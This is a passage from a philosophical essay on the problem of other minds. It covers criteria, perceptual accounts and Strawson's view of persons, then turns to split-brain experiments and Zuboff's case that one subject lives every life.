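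This seems to claim more than the argument about the diary supports, because a community of zombies could have taught Ben English and corrected his mistakes. A follower of Wittgenstein would object that talk of such zombies makes no sense, but that objection needs a further argument about how pain is connected with behaviour.

### Can Ben think about a pain that is not his?

Malcolm had another objection to learning about pain from one's own case. Even if Ben could give "pain" a meaning that way, it might mean only "my pain". The argument from analogy is meant to free him from epistemological solipsism, but it would then leave him in conceptual solipsism, unable to make sense of pain that isn't his own.

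Ben might answer that Ada has the same thing he has when his tooth aches. Wittgenstein thought this explained nothing. He compared it to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We know what "the same time" means, but our way of telling the time of day does not apply on the sun.

The comparison works only if Ben's idea of pain depends on the pain being his. Colin McGinn describes the worry as being about a first-person element in what Ben learns by introspection, but such an element may not exist. David Hume reported that when he looked inside himself he found perceptions but no self. Saul Kripke linked this with Wittgenstein's difficulty: if Ben finds no self that has the pain, he cannot start from the idea of his own self having a pain and then substitute Ada's.

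But Hume's report also suggests a solution. If Ben finds only a throbbing pain, and no extra feature that marks it as his, his idea of pain need not be limited to himself. He can think of a pain like that occurring elsewhere. He still lacks an account of what would make it Ada's, but that is a question about subjects rather than about the meaning of "pain".

### Strawson on saying "I am in pain"

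P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that people can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they are also prepared to ascribe them to others. The word "mine" distinguishes one's own experiences from other people's, so if Ben could make no sense of a pain that was not his, he would add nothing by calling a pain "mine". Gareth Evans later claimed more generally that to understand the thought that Tom is angry, you must be able to think of other people as angry.

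If Strawson is right, the argument from analogy cannot explain how Ben comes to think of others as having experiences, because he must already be able to think of them that way to understand its starting point. Strawson explained this ability by treating the concept of a person as basic. In his view, a person is a single thing that can both weigh ten stone and have a toothache, and we have this concept before we have the idea of a mind that a body might or might not have.

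This is a promising answer to conceptual solipsism, but it does not refute someone who merely denies that other people have experiences. Ben can be prepared to ascribe pain to others even if none of them has ever felt any, just as a person can understand what it would be for a house to be haunted without knowing that any house is.

Thornton rejects even Strawson's objection to the argument from analogy. When Ben is in pain, he does not first notice a pain and then work out whose it is. In *The Blue Book*, Wittgenstein compared saying "I have pain" to moaning and held that neither makes a statement about a particular person. If "I" does not pick anyone out, Ben can use it without distinguishing himself from other people.

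This reply is not much help to anyone who wants to reason from their own case. "I am in pain" can be a premise in an argument, whereas a moan cannot, because it is neither true nor false. Ben might reason that if he is in pain he should see a dentist, and that since he is in pain, he should see one. When he tells the receptionist that he is in pain, she learns something about him in particular. Ben can apparently say "I am in pain" without first identifying himself, although what he says is true because of his own state. But the argument from analogy then compares Ben with Ada, and he needs to distinguish between them to understand that comparison.

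### Criteria

Followers of Wittgenstein also offer an account of how we learn about minds from behaviour. Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. In one of his examples, doctors define angina, a throat infection, by the presence of a certain bacillus, so finding the bacillus is the criterion for saying that someone has angina. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, because doctors had to learn from experience that it accompanies the bacillus.

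On the criterial view, wincing and groaning are criteria of pain. Their connection to pain is part of what "pain" means, so nobody had to discover it. But the connection is looser than a definition, since people sometimes pretend to be in pain. In Bruce Aune's example, part of what we mean by an itch is something that makes us inclined to scratch, so scratching is evidence of an itch.

Thornton supports a link of this kind with the example of a cartoonist who, to draw an angry table, has to give it something like a human face or posture. The example shows how we recognise and depict anger. It does not show that only things with suitable bodies and behaviour can be angry, since a completely paralysed patient might be furious and show no sign of it.

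In 1965 Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor questioned the main argument for criteria. According to that argument, if one thing lets us tell that another is present, either it is a criterion or people have found that the two are correlated. Chihara and Fodor pointed out that scientists who detect particles often rely instead on a whole theory that is simple and plausible and makes good predictions. Children could learn about pains and beliefs in a similar way, as parts of a system for explaining what people do. This is a good reply to the claim that we need criteria, but it relies on inference to the best explanation and so faces the problem of zombies again.

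Criteria do not clearly defeat the sceptic either. Crispin Wright treats them as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn a judgement based on them. If Ada winces and Ben has no reason to think she is pretending, he may reasonably say that she is in pain. Wright accepts that this leaves some room for scepticism. John McDowell objected that if Ben's evidence is compatible with Ada feeling nothing, it does not give him knowledge that she is in pain. Even if the conventions of English entitle us to call a wincing person "in pain", they do not guarantee that the person feels anything.

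Feser (2020), in *Other minds and modern philosophy*, suggests that Wittgenstein may have regarded our knowledge of other minds as tacit, more like a skill than a conclusion. This fits everyday life, where people rarely infer that their friends are conscious. But Ben could use the same skill just as successfully among zombies.

### Seeing that someone is in pain

The idea that we perceive other minds is older than the dispute about criteria. In a 1919 paper, Nathalie Duddington argued that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. She thought it ridiculous to suppose that a two-year-old who understands "mother is angry" must first have studied its own angry voice and face. She held that even a six-month-old baby is aware of its mother as different in kind from the pram she is pushing. O'Brien (2025) returns to Duddington's paper in *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others'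 Minds*.

Duddington did not claim that we can see everything in another mind, just as perceiving a table does not show us its atoms. When we pass strangers in the street, we may see little more than that they are people and not walking mannequins.

The German philosopher Max Scheler had made a similar proposal in 1913. He thought that we are directly acquainted with people's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing. He also distinguished perceiving a feeling from sharing it or caring about it. In his example, someone might see a crying child's face without seeing distress in it, see the distress but remain indifferent, or see it and feel sorry for the child.

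According to O'Brien, looking at a body can tell us about a mind because a person's actions are themselves part of their mental life. When Ada speaks or turns to look at Ben, he perceives mental events as well as bodily movements. Mill had asked how he knew that the "walking and speaking" figures around him had minds, and O'Brien suggests that he had partly answered his own question by describing them that way. A solipsist can reply that Ben perceives only movements and sounds. O'Brien disagrees but admits that her account will do little to persuade someone who rejects its view of action.

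### Which perceptual accounts answer the sceptic?

McDowell claims that perception can give us knowledge that withstands radical doubt. When Ada is expressing pain, Ben sees her expressing it, and what he sees could not occur without the pain. When she is pretending, he sees only something that looks like an expression of pain. Even if he cannot tell these situations apart, his evidence need not be equally poor in both. On this view, that people sometimes deceive us gives us no reason to think they might all be zombies.

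This helps with a common sceptical argument, which assumes that what Ben perceives is no better in the good case than in the bad one. But McDowell's answer, that Ben can know Ada is in pain, depends on her really being in pain. If everyone else is a zombie, Ben is always in the bad case, and he might not notice the difference. McDowell wrote in 1994 that he wanted to show how it might be "intellectually respectable" to ignore sceptical questions rather than to answer them.

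Fred Dretske agreed that we cannot see another person's anger, but he thought we can see that they are angry, just as we can see that someone is wealthy without seeing their wealth. Suppose Sally knows her husband, Tom, well, and in the circumstances he would not look angry to her unless he were. Then, according to Dretske, she can see that he is angry.

Dretske thought that Sally presupposes that Tom has a mind and does not learn it this way. His account therefore explains how we know what people feel, but it does not answer the radical sceptic. Only something with a mind can be angry, so his account also implies that Sally can know that Tom is angry without knowing something that obviously follows, that he has a mind. Dretske accepted that knowledge does not always extend to what follows from it. Many philosophers find this less plausible than the claim that Sally knows Tom has a mind.

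Quassim Cassam combined the two accounts in 2007. Like Dretske, he held that Ben can see that Ada is in pain without seeing the pain itself. Like McDowell, he held that her behaviour can reveal the pain and is not just a reliable sign of it. He concluded that Ben can know both what Ada feels and that she is a thinking, feeling being. Avramides, who compared the three philosophers in work published in 2023, considers this conclusion the main difference between Cassam and Dretske. But Cassam's answer to the sceptic still relies on the claim that behaviour reveals minds, which the sceptic disputes.

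### Being looked at

Some recent work starts from what other people do to us. Naomi Eilan argued in 2025 that no amount of perception alone makes us aware of another "I" with its own point of view. O'Brien thinks perception can give us knowledge of other minds, but she agrees that it leaves out something important. In her example, you are reading on a tube train and notice a stranger looking at you. The stranger looks away when you look up, then looks at you again when you go back to your book. You begin to feel self-conscious and aware of how you look from the outside.

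O'Brien draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought there was something like Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" for the existence of other people. A passenger who feels self-conscious can reflect that somebody's look has made them feel this way, and conclude that other minds exist. O'Brien claims that embarrassment, shame and pride would make no sense to us if we did not take other people to exist, so we could not seriously give up that belief and still understand our own minds. She does not offer the passenger's reasoning as a proof from neutral premises.

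This may be true, and it would help explain why solipsism is so disturbing. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that philosophers are reluctant to doubt other minds because it would be tragic to have nobody to lecture to. He thought they should put such feelings aside and follow the argument. O'Brien replies that emotions can be a source of knowledge.

But a feeling can involve the thought of another person even when there is no such person. People feel self-conscious in front of a security camera that has been switched off. O'Brien accepts that the passenger could be wrong about a particular stranger, but she maintains that the capacity for self-consciousness still commits the passenger to the existence of others. A solipsist could admit to having that commitment and still ask whether others exist.

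Stanley Cavell, whose view Avramides also takes up in her 2023 work, thought that the sceptic has a genuine worry but mistakes it for a lack of knowledge. For Cavell, our basic relation to other people is acknowledgement, which we show in how we treat them. He also argued that the problem has two sides, since other people have to know me as well. He thought part of the sceptic's anxiety is a fear of not being understood, which the sceptic projects onto others, so that they seem unknowable. This may explain well why people care about the problem, but it does not show that solipsism is false, since Ben could respond kindly to Ada's groans even if she were a zombie.

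### Do these answers require more than one subject?

Pargetter assumed that a subject other than himself has the injured man's pain, but his argument does not need this assumption. If the pain explains the man's groans, it explains them no matter who has it. We can likewise use Chalmers's law to determine which systems have experiences, but not whether those experiences have one subject or many.

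The physicist John Wheeler once suggested to Richard Feynman that all electrons might be the same electron, travelling back and forth in time. The idea did not work out, but it shows that one can accept the evidence for electrons and still ask how many there are. Similarly, an open individualist can accept the evidence for pains in other bodies and still hold that a single subject feels them all.

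Strawson's account distinguishes Ada from Ben because it treats them as two persons with different bodies. He doubted that we could count souls except by counting the persons who have them. An open individualist can agree that there are two persons in the waiting room but deny that each has a subject of their own. Wittgenstein's remark about "I have pain" does not settle how many subjects there are, because if "I" picks nobody out, we cannot count subjects from its use.

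Perceptual accounts usually assume that there are at least two minds. Duddington wrote that when we perceive someone's pain, we are aware of it as somebody else's. Ben "contemplates" Ada's pain, in her terms, but does not "enjoy" it, meaning he does not feel it himself. Edith Stein thought that this separation was essential to our experience of others, and that if Ben understood Ada perfectly, he would be Ada.

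Ben does not feel Ada's pain in the stream of experience from which he observes her. An open individualist would say that he feels it in another stream, hers, which is not integrated with the first. The example of the embarrassed passenger on the train raises the same issue. Being looked at requires a second point of view, but it requires a second subject only if one subject cannot have two points of view that are cut off from each other.

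## How to tell one subject from two: privacy and divided brains

Ayer thought telepathy gave no better access to another mind than the telephone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if Ada's toothache occurred in Ben's stream of consciousness, it would be his experience and not hers. Ayer contrasted our ignorance of other minds with our ignorance of history. It is an accident that Ben was born too late to watch the Battle of Hastings, but "it is not an accident that one is not someone else".

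Ayer's point combines the trivial claim that Ben has whatever experiences he has with the claim that none of them can also be Ada's. The second claim is not trivial, since a bank account that is mine may also be my wife's. If telepathy gave Ben an exact copy of Ada's ache, there would be two aches, just as there are two matching ashtrays on Zuboff's coffee table, and Ayer would be right. But if a single ache could occur in two streams of consciousness, Ben could feel Ada's ache itself. He might still have to infer that she feels it too, but the ache would not be private.

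The privacy of experience therefore depends partly on whether one experience can have two subjects, and open individualism depends on whether one subject can have two streams of experience. Both questions require a criterion for counting subjects. Experiences might belong to the same subject if they occur in the same body or brain, if they are integrated, or if they belong to the same soul. The first two criteria give the same count for most people, who have one brain and one integrated stream. A few unusual brains make it possible to test them separately.

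### Twins with linked brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are conjoined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensory signals to the cortex. The journalist Susan Dominus wrote about them in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011. According to their family, Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, had covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and electrodes on the first twin's scalp picked up a response.

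This evidence is thin, since much of it is family anecdotes and an electrical response does not show that the twin saw a flash. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on what each twin experiences. Researchers could show one twin a randomly chosen picture and ask the other what it was, while ruling out whispers and small head movements.

Even a perfect score would leave two explanations open. One signal might cause two experiences, as one broadcast produces pictures on two televisions, or there might be a single experience that both twins have. If the ketchup story is accurate, most people would still count two subjects, because one twin enjoyed the taste and the other was disgusted. But one person can also be both attracted to and disgusted by the same food. The twins' reactions suggest two subjects because the enjoyment and the disgust do not seem to have been integrated.

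### A word flashed to one side

Split-brain patients raise the opposite possibility, that one body contains two streams of consciousness. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing such patients at Caltech in the 1960s.

The experiments rely on how the brain is wired. The left hemisphere receives the right half of the visual field, controls the right hand and usually produces speech. The right hemisphere receives the left half of the visual field and controls the left hand. The patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen while the experimenter flashes a word or picture to one side, too briefly for the patient's eyes to move to it.

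*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the classic results. Split-brain patients could name an object pictured on the right. When the picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the object. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and he could not explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* gives an example in which the word "TAXABLE" straddles the middle of the screen. Asked to read it aloud, the patient says "ABLE", but the left hand writes "TAX".

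Sometimes a patient's drawing misleadingly seemed to combine the two sides. When a patient called J.W. saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) recount in *Unifying control over the body* that when he saw "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never the food.

*A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) described P.S. as the first split-brain patient who clearly had "double conscious processes". Unusually, both of his hemispheres had extensive language skills. When asked what job he wanted, P.S. said aloud that he would be a draftsman, but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". This is stronger evidence of two minds than a failure to name a picture, because the two answers express different ambitions.

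Outside the laboratory, most of these patients seemed ordinary and reported feeling unchanged by the operation. Even some striking laboratory results had more than one possible explanation. In one experiment, a number appeared on Joe's left and he guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he got it right. This could be two people communicating or, as de Haan and colleagues note, one person who knew the number but had trouble finding the word for it.

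### Pinto's challenge

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients and found that they noticed things anywhere in the visual field. The patients reported location, orientation and identity well above chance whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even when the analysis included only trials on which they felt confident. The textbook account predicts instead that the left hand can answer only for the left side of the screen, and the mouth and right hand only for the right. The patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides, which confirms that their perception was divided. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

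One patient matched pictures to each other better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. The pattern was the same whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or aloud. If only the left hemisphere could speak and it had no access to the left side of the screen, his spoken answers should have been poor for everything that appeared there.

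Volz and colleagues replied that one hemisphere might be cueing the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, a process called cross-cueing. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer to name larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Pinto's patients had lived with divided brains for years, long enough to develop such tricks. Volz and colleagues also pointed out that simple signals may cross through deeper parts of the brain, and that either hemisphere can guide either hand well enough to point.

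In Pinto's experiment on locating shapes, the patient responded about equally fast with either hand, which seems to leave little time for hints. But Pinto's team did not report reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay would have been most revealing. The two sides also emphasise different results. Volz and colleagues say that when the "wrong" hemisphere had to answer in the location experiment, the patient could report where a shape was but not what it was, as cross-cueing would predict. Pinto's team, summarising many tasks, says that the patient reported identity well above chance.

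Volz and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment as evidence for two streams of visual consciousness in split-brain patients. The patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the left and right sides, while people with intact brains gained nothing from the division. But independent processing does not require separate consciousness. When healthy people track several moving objects, each hemisphere follows those in its own half of the visual field, yet a single person seems to see all of them.

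### New patients in Germany

*Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) reports that Pinto wanted to repeat his tests on more patients, but surgeons now rarely perform the full operation. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on four new patients from a hospital in Bielefeld. Three had a fully cut corpus callosum. The surgeon of the fourth, B.T., had stopped early and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back.

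In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other hand. In another, patients named objects held in their left hand.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch located on same hand | Touch located on other hand | Left-hand objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
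| N.R. | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

T.J.'s results are the most convincing. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there, though the same hand could locate every touch. Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients show the classic division and no sign of unified control.

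Some of the other evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. N.R. named three of five left-hand objects, and a score that high would happen by luck about 6% of the time if each guess had a one in five chance of being right. The study counts this as a failure but B.T.'s four out of five as a success. N.R. could also follow spoken instructions with either hand. In the visual test, patients answered only in speech, so the test could not show whether they would have done better responding with a hand, which was the main point of Pinto's experiments.

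In a more direct test, some of these patients later did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. Michael Miller, who co-wrote both the reply to Pinto and the Bielefeld study, reports in abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) that he found no indication of unified control. At the same meeting, Edward de Haan defended the results from the earlier patients but drew a more cautious conclusion. The 2017 paper had said that the operation "does not create" two perceivers, and de Haan now says that it "does not necessarily create" two agents. The results may conflict because the patients differ, either in their brains or in how long they have had to adapt.

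*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that scans of B.T.'s brain, taken six years after surgery, unexpectedly showed the two hemispheres as synchronised as in a normal brain. The researchers suspect that his brain rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres.

### One subject, two, or no definite number

If a subject is a human animal, a split-brain patient is one subject whatever the experiments show, and the Hogan twins are usually counted as two. This is a sensible way to count patients, but we cannot use it to determine whether T.J.'s left hand and her speech express the experiences of one subject or two, because the count would be one in either case. Counting brains is no easier. If connections deep below the cortex are enough to give T.J. one brain, the twins' thalamic bridge might give them one brain as well.

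The strongest support for the two-subject reading comes from the idea of integration. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposes that a conscious system is one whose parts share more information with one another than with anything outside it. In his model, cutting the connections between the hemispheres splits one such system into two. Christof Koch, who supports the theory, argues that at some point during the operation, cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two, and that B.T.'s surgeon stopped before that point.

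Koch's theory gives a definite number, but integration comes in degrees and need not divide experiences into separate groups. Suppose a split-brain patient feels anxious while reading "TAX" with one hemisphere and "ABLE" with the other. Emotional arousal seems to reach both hemispheres, so the anxiety might be integrated with each word even though the words are not integrated with each other. If integrated experiences always have the same subject, the anxious subject reads both words, so there is only one subject. But if experiences that are not integrated always have different subjects, there must be two. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that there are two anxieties, or that one anxiety has two subjects, which Ayer ruled out. We could also accept that one subject can have experiences that are not integrated.

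The philosopher Tim Bayne rejects that last option. According to his Unity Thesis, all the experiences a subject has at one time must be unified. He supports this by pointing out that our experiences seem to belong together whenever we introspect. Bayne applies the thesis to human beings as animals, and he argues that split-brain patients do not violate it. If the thesis held for all subjects, open individualism would be false, because Ada's ache and Ben's comfort occur at the same time and are not unified.

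But introspection is poor evidence for such a strong claim. If one subject had two unconnected streams, neither would contain anything that revealed the other, so each would still seem complete from within, as Zuboff says of split-brain patients.

De Haan and colleagues take the one-subject reading seriously. They suggest that a single agent might experience unintegrated information, as when the sound and picture of a film are out of step. The comparison is imperfect because a viewer notices the mismatch by experiencing sound and picture together, and these patients cannot experience the two sides of the screen together. They also cite recurrent processing theory, according to which a mind can remain unified even when its information is not integrated. The paper's twelve authors hold different views, and they conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a divided brain has one first-person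 perspective or two.

In one proposed experiment that might help, researchers would ask both hemispheres to choose freely among four options by imagining something, and a scanner would read each hemisphere's choice. If the choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that one mind had made them, which would be good evidence for two decision-makers. But an open individualist thinks that one subject makes both Ada's choices and Ben's, so even this result would not settle the number of subjects unless we assumed that each decision-maker has its own subject.

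Thomas Nagel concluded that split-brain patients may have no countable number of minds. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), he considers and rejects five descriptions of these patients, including one mind in the speaking hemisphere, one oddly divided mind, two minds all the time, and two minds only during experiments. The right hemisphere behaves too intelligently to be an automaton, but the patients are too well coordinated in daily life to be two people. It also seems arbitrary to suppose that a second mind appears only during experiments. Polcyn notes in *Split Brains* that Derek Parfit also thought these patients had no countable number of minds. Saltuo's thesis reaches a similar view through partial unity, the idea that some of a patient's experiences are unified with each other and others are not.

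Parfit also imagined dividing his mind for a few minutes during a physics exam, so that each hand could work on a different approach. He would have two streams of consciousness, and in each he would be unaware of the calculations in the other. He argued that we cannot explain why the experiences in one stream belong together by saying that Parfit has them all, because he also has those in the other stream. If he is right, one person can have two separate streams at once. Open individualism requires this to be possible, but Parfit did not believe in a separately existing subject who owned both streams.

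We can easily accept that "mind" has no precise meaning here, just as there may be no exact number of clouds in the sky, but it is harder to accept the same of "subject". Before the operation, T.J. could have wondered whether she would feel a comb in her left hand afterwards. It seems that the answer must be yes or no, but perhaps only because most people's experiences are always unified.

Surgery can also remove the behaviour that gives us our only evidence of consciousness. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that such a hemisphere keeps a pattern of activity found in normal resting brains. We don't know whether it is conscious. If it is, it has its own stream of consciousness but cannot show this through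 speech or hand movements.

### One soul or a thousand

A believer in souls might say that a patient has one subject if one soul has all the patient's experiences, and two if there are two souls. But nobody knows how to tell which is the case, because the surgeon would not see a soul divide, and both answers fit everything the patient says and does.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant raised a similar difficulty about souls over time. He compared them to a row of elastic balls. When one ball strikes the next, it passes on its motion, and a soul might pass on all its thoughts and memories to a successor in the same way. The last soul would remember the whole life as its own even though it had only just taken over. Ada's memory of a bad night therefore does not show that the soul she has now was there last night.

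P. F. Strawson, who developed Kant's argument in the 1960s, applied it to souls at a single time. Suppose a professor says that he has one soul. Strawson asks how he knows that there are not a thousand, all thinking the same thoughts at once and all expressing them through his mouth. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If souls are things that we can count, there must be a difference between one soul and a thousand.
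2. A thousand souls in one body could have exactly similar experiences, so neither the professor's behaviour nor anything he finds by introspection would reveal how many there were.
3. We cannot distinguish the souls by where they are either, since a soul is not supposed to occupy a place of its own.
4. So we have no way of counting souls, unless we first count persons and then stipulate that each person has one.

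A defender of souls can reply that assuming one soul is simpler than assuming a thousand. Strawson's deeper objection is that we have not said what would make it the case that there is one soul rather than two, so we do not know what the simpler hypothesis is.

The argument counts equally against one soul that has everybody's experiences. If we cannot distinguish one soul from a thousand in a single body, we cannot distinguish one soul from eight billion in eight billion bodies either. The thousand souls all have the same experiences, whereas Ada has an ache and Ben does not. But different experiences can belong to one soul, since Ben hears a drill and feels a chair, and nobody gives him a separate soul for each. The difference between Ada's ache and Ben's comfort would show that there are two souls only if experiences that are not integrated cannot belong to the same soul, which the open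 individualist denies.

This removes the usual objection that we know by common sense that there is one soul for each person. But it doesn't support the claim that there is only one soul, since that is also a claim about how many souls there are. An open individualist who agrees with Strawson that there are two persons in the waiting room still has to explain what a subject is, if it is neither a person nor a soul.

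## One subject living every life: open individualism

Zuboff thinks a subject need not be any special kind of thing, and that even half a brain could be one. He is more interested in what makes an experience mine. He thinks a pain is mine because it is immediate, meaning directly present to whatever is having it, and that whatever has an immediate experience is therefore me. Most people would say instead that I am a particular thing, such as a body or a soul, and that a pain is mine if that thing has it. Ada's ache and Ben's comfort are both immediate, as is every other experience, so Zuboff concludes that all experiences have a single subject.

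Zuboff defended this view at length in his book *Finding Myself* (December 2025). Thomas Nagel wrote the foreword, and the host reads from it in *Is your existence improbable?* (2026), an interview with Zuboff on the podcast People Who Read People. Nagel expected many readers to find the conclusion outrageous, but he thought the book was important because the mind's relation to the world is too mysterious for anyone to dismiss a radical view without considering it.

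Kolak, who introduced the names closed, empty and open individualism in *I Am You*, reached the same conclusion by examining the borders between people. Ada and Ben differ in body, memory, character and place. A closed individualist thinks that at least one of these differences marks a border between two subjects. Kolak accepted that the differences are real but denied that any of them marks such a border. He compared people to the oceans, which have separate names but form one body of water. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because water flows between oceans but nothing flows between Ada's and Ben's streams of consciousness.

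Like open individualists, empty individualists doubt that bodies or memories could keep a subject the same, but they conclude that no subject lasts. Qualia Computing's *Ontological Qualia* (2015) attributes this view to David Hume, Derek Parfit and some branches of Buddhism.

### What stays the same if there is only one subject

An open individualist does not expect Ben to feel a twinge when a dentist drills Ada's tooth. Zuboff denies that conscious beings can communicate by extrasensory means, and he thinks the two halves of a divided brain are as cut off from each other on his view as on any other. He does not believe in a universal soul either. Pointing out that many different books are all instances of writing does not add another book to the library, and Zuboff thinks his view likewise adds no new substance to the world.

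In the People Who Read People interview, Zuboff also rejected the idea of a common mind that combines everyone's thoughts. He considers universalism neutral about whether minds are physical and whether God exists. This neutrality makes it easy to reconcile with neuroscience, but it means that no brain scan or experiment could confirm it. The case for it has to come from thought experiments and, Zuboff believes, from the fact of one's own existence.

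The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues in Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025) that every experience could be mine even though I know about so few of them. A universal subject would not have to be aware of them all at once, the way a security guard watches a dozen camera feeds. I was aware of last night's dreams while I was having them, even if I have since forgotten them completely, and other people's experiences could be mine in the same way. Zuboff's example of a forgotten experience is the fifth bite of a breakfast 38 days ago.

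Ada's ache is happening now, unlike a forgotten breakfast. Mørch replies that it is happening somewhere else, and that a difference in place might cut off one subject's experiences from each other just as a difference in time does. This seems enough to show that open individualism is coherent. But most people can count the forgotten breakfast as their own because their own body ate it, and an open individualist needs to show that this is the wrong reason.

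### Two brains on an operating table

Zuboff came up with his first argument in 1961, soon after starting high school, when a friend told him that Soviet scientists had tried to swap the brains of dogs. In the argument, a scientist removes Ben's brain, makes an exact duplicate and puts the two at opposite ends of a table. Electrodes give both brains the signals that Ben's would have received in the waiting room, so both support an experience of sitting there and hearing the drill. The scientist then swaps the brains a quarter at a time, too quickly to disturb their activity.

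1. At the start there seem to be two subjects, one at each end of the table.
2. Exchanging one quarter does not move either subject, and it does not turn a quarter of either subject into somebody else.
3. The same goes for the second, third and fourth quarters, so each subject ends up where it began.
4. If the scientist had instead picked up the two whole brains and swapped them, each subject would have moved to the other end.
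5. Both procedures leave the same matter in the same places, doing the same things.
6. A mere difference in history cannot determine which subject is where, so there was only one subject all along.

A closed individualist can reject the last step, because history often determines which thing is which. If two identical ships gradually exchange all their planks, each stays in its own harbour, whereas if they sail past each other, they change harbours. The same wood could end up in the same places either way, but nobody concludes that there was only ever one ship. Zuboff allows that a brain, like a ship's timber, can be half in one place and half in another, but he thinks a subject cannot be, because an experience is either mine or not. Parfit, however, thought that it could be neither true nor false that someone is me. If he was right, there may be no answer to who is where halfway through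 the exchange.

Zuboff illustrates his conclusion with *Huckleberry Finn*. Two copies of the book contain the same novel and the same Huck. In talks, he has cut two copies of a novel down the spine and exchanged their halves, which mixes up the copies but leaves the novel unchanged. On his account, an experience is like the novel, and each brain that supports it is like a copy.

On this view, if Ada had an exact duplicate in another town with an exactly similar toothache, there would be only one toothache. A dentist who numbed one patient would bring some relief, but the toothache would continue, just as a novel still exists after someone burns one copy. It seems more natural to say that there were two toothaches and the dentist stopped one.

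### A concert and some dull studying

Ada and Ben are not duplicates and have different experiences, so Zuboff needs another argument to show that they share a subject. He adapts Parfit's story of the divided physics exam. You want to hear a concert on the radio tonight, but you also have to study dreary material. You arrange for the concert to reach only your right hemisphere and the studying only your left, then press a button that anaesthetises your corpus callosum for the evening. What kind of evening will you have?

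If a stroke had destroyed your left hemisphere, you would have heard the concert, and if it had destroyed the right, you would have studied. Zuboff finds it incredible that either experience would stop being yours just because the other hemisphere was working too. He concludes that you have both experiences, though neither contains any sign of the other. Similarly, Kolak argued in *Room for a view* (2008) that personal identity survives when a person divides completely. Nearly everyone else who had written on the subject disagreed.

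When the anaesthetic wears off, you will remember both the music and the studying. Zuboff told People Who Read People that these memories reveal that both experiences were already yours, rather than making them yours in retrospect. He also mentioned the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time. If your hemispheres took turns in this way, nobody would doubt that you had first one experience and then the other. He thinks it can make no difference to you whether the experiences occur in turn or at once.

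The evening illustrates how one subject could have two experiences that are not integrated. But the two hemispheres belong to one body and were parts of one working brain that afternoon. A closed individualist can say that this is why both experiences are yours. If that is right, nothing follows about Ada and Ben.

Zuboff answers by returning to the duplicate brains. Suppose one now registers a jab in the back while the other registers a familiar voice. If they shared a subject until then, there is no more reason to think that the subject feels one experience next than the other, so it feels both, even though the two brains are made of different matter, their contents now differ, and nothing integrates them. This argument would be powerful if the exchange of quarters had established that there was one subject to begin with.

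In the interview, Zuboff also argues from the disagreement between traditional theories of personal identity. Some philosophers think I last as long as my brain or body does. They point out that I could lose all my memories and still have reason to dread tomorrow's operation. John Locke's followers think I last as long as my mental life continues, and they point out that it might continue in another body. Zuboff thinks each side is right that the other's condition is unnecessary, and that accepting both points leads to universalism.

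Even if being the same person requires neither the same body nor the same memories, it does not follow that everyone is the same person. If you can get into a building with either a key or a code, neither one is necessary, but you still need one of them. Ben has neither Ada's body nor her memories, so he can still be a different person from her.

### From Ben to Ada in small steps

Zuboff's continuum argument is meant to rule out body and memory together as conditions for being a particular person. If one of Ben's atoms, genes or memories had been different, he would still have existed, just as fully. More tiny differences could be added one at a time until the result was a being with Ada's body and memories. If none of these differences would have removed Ben or made him less than fully present, he would have been fully present in that being.

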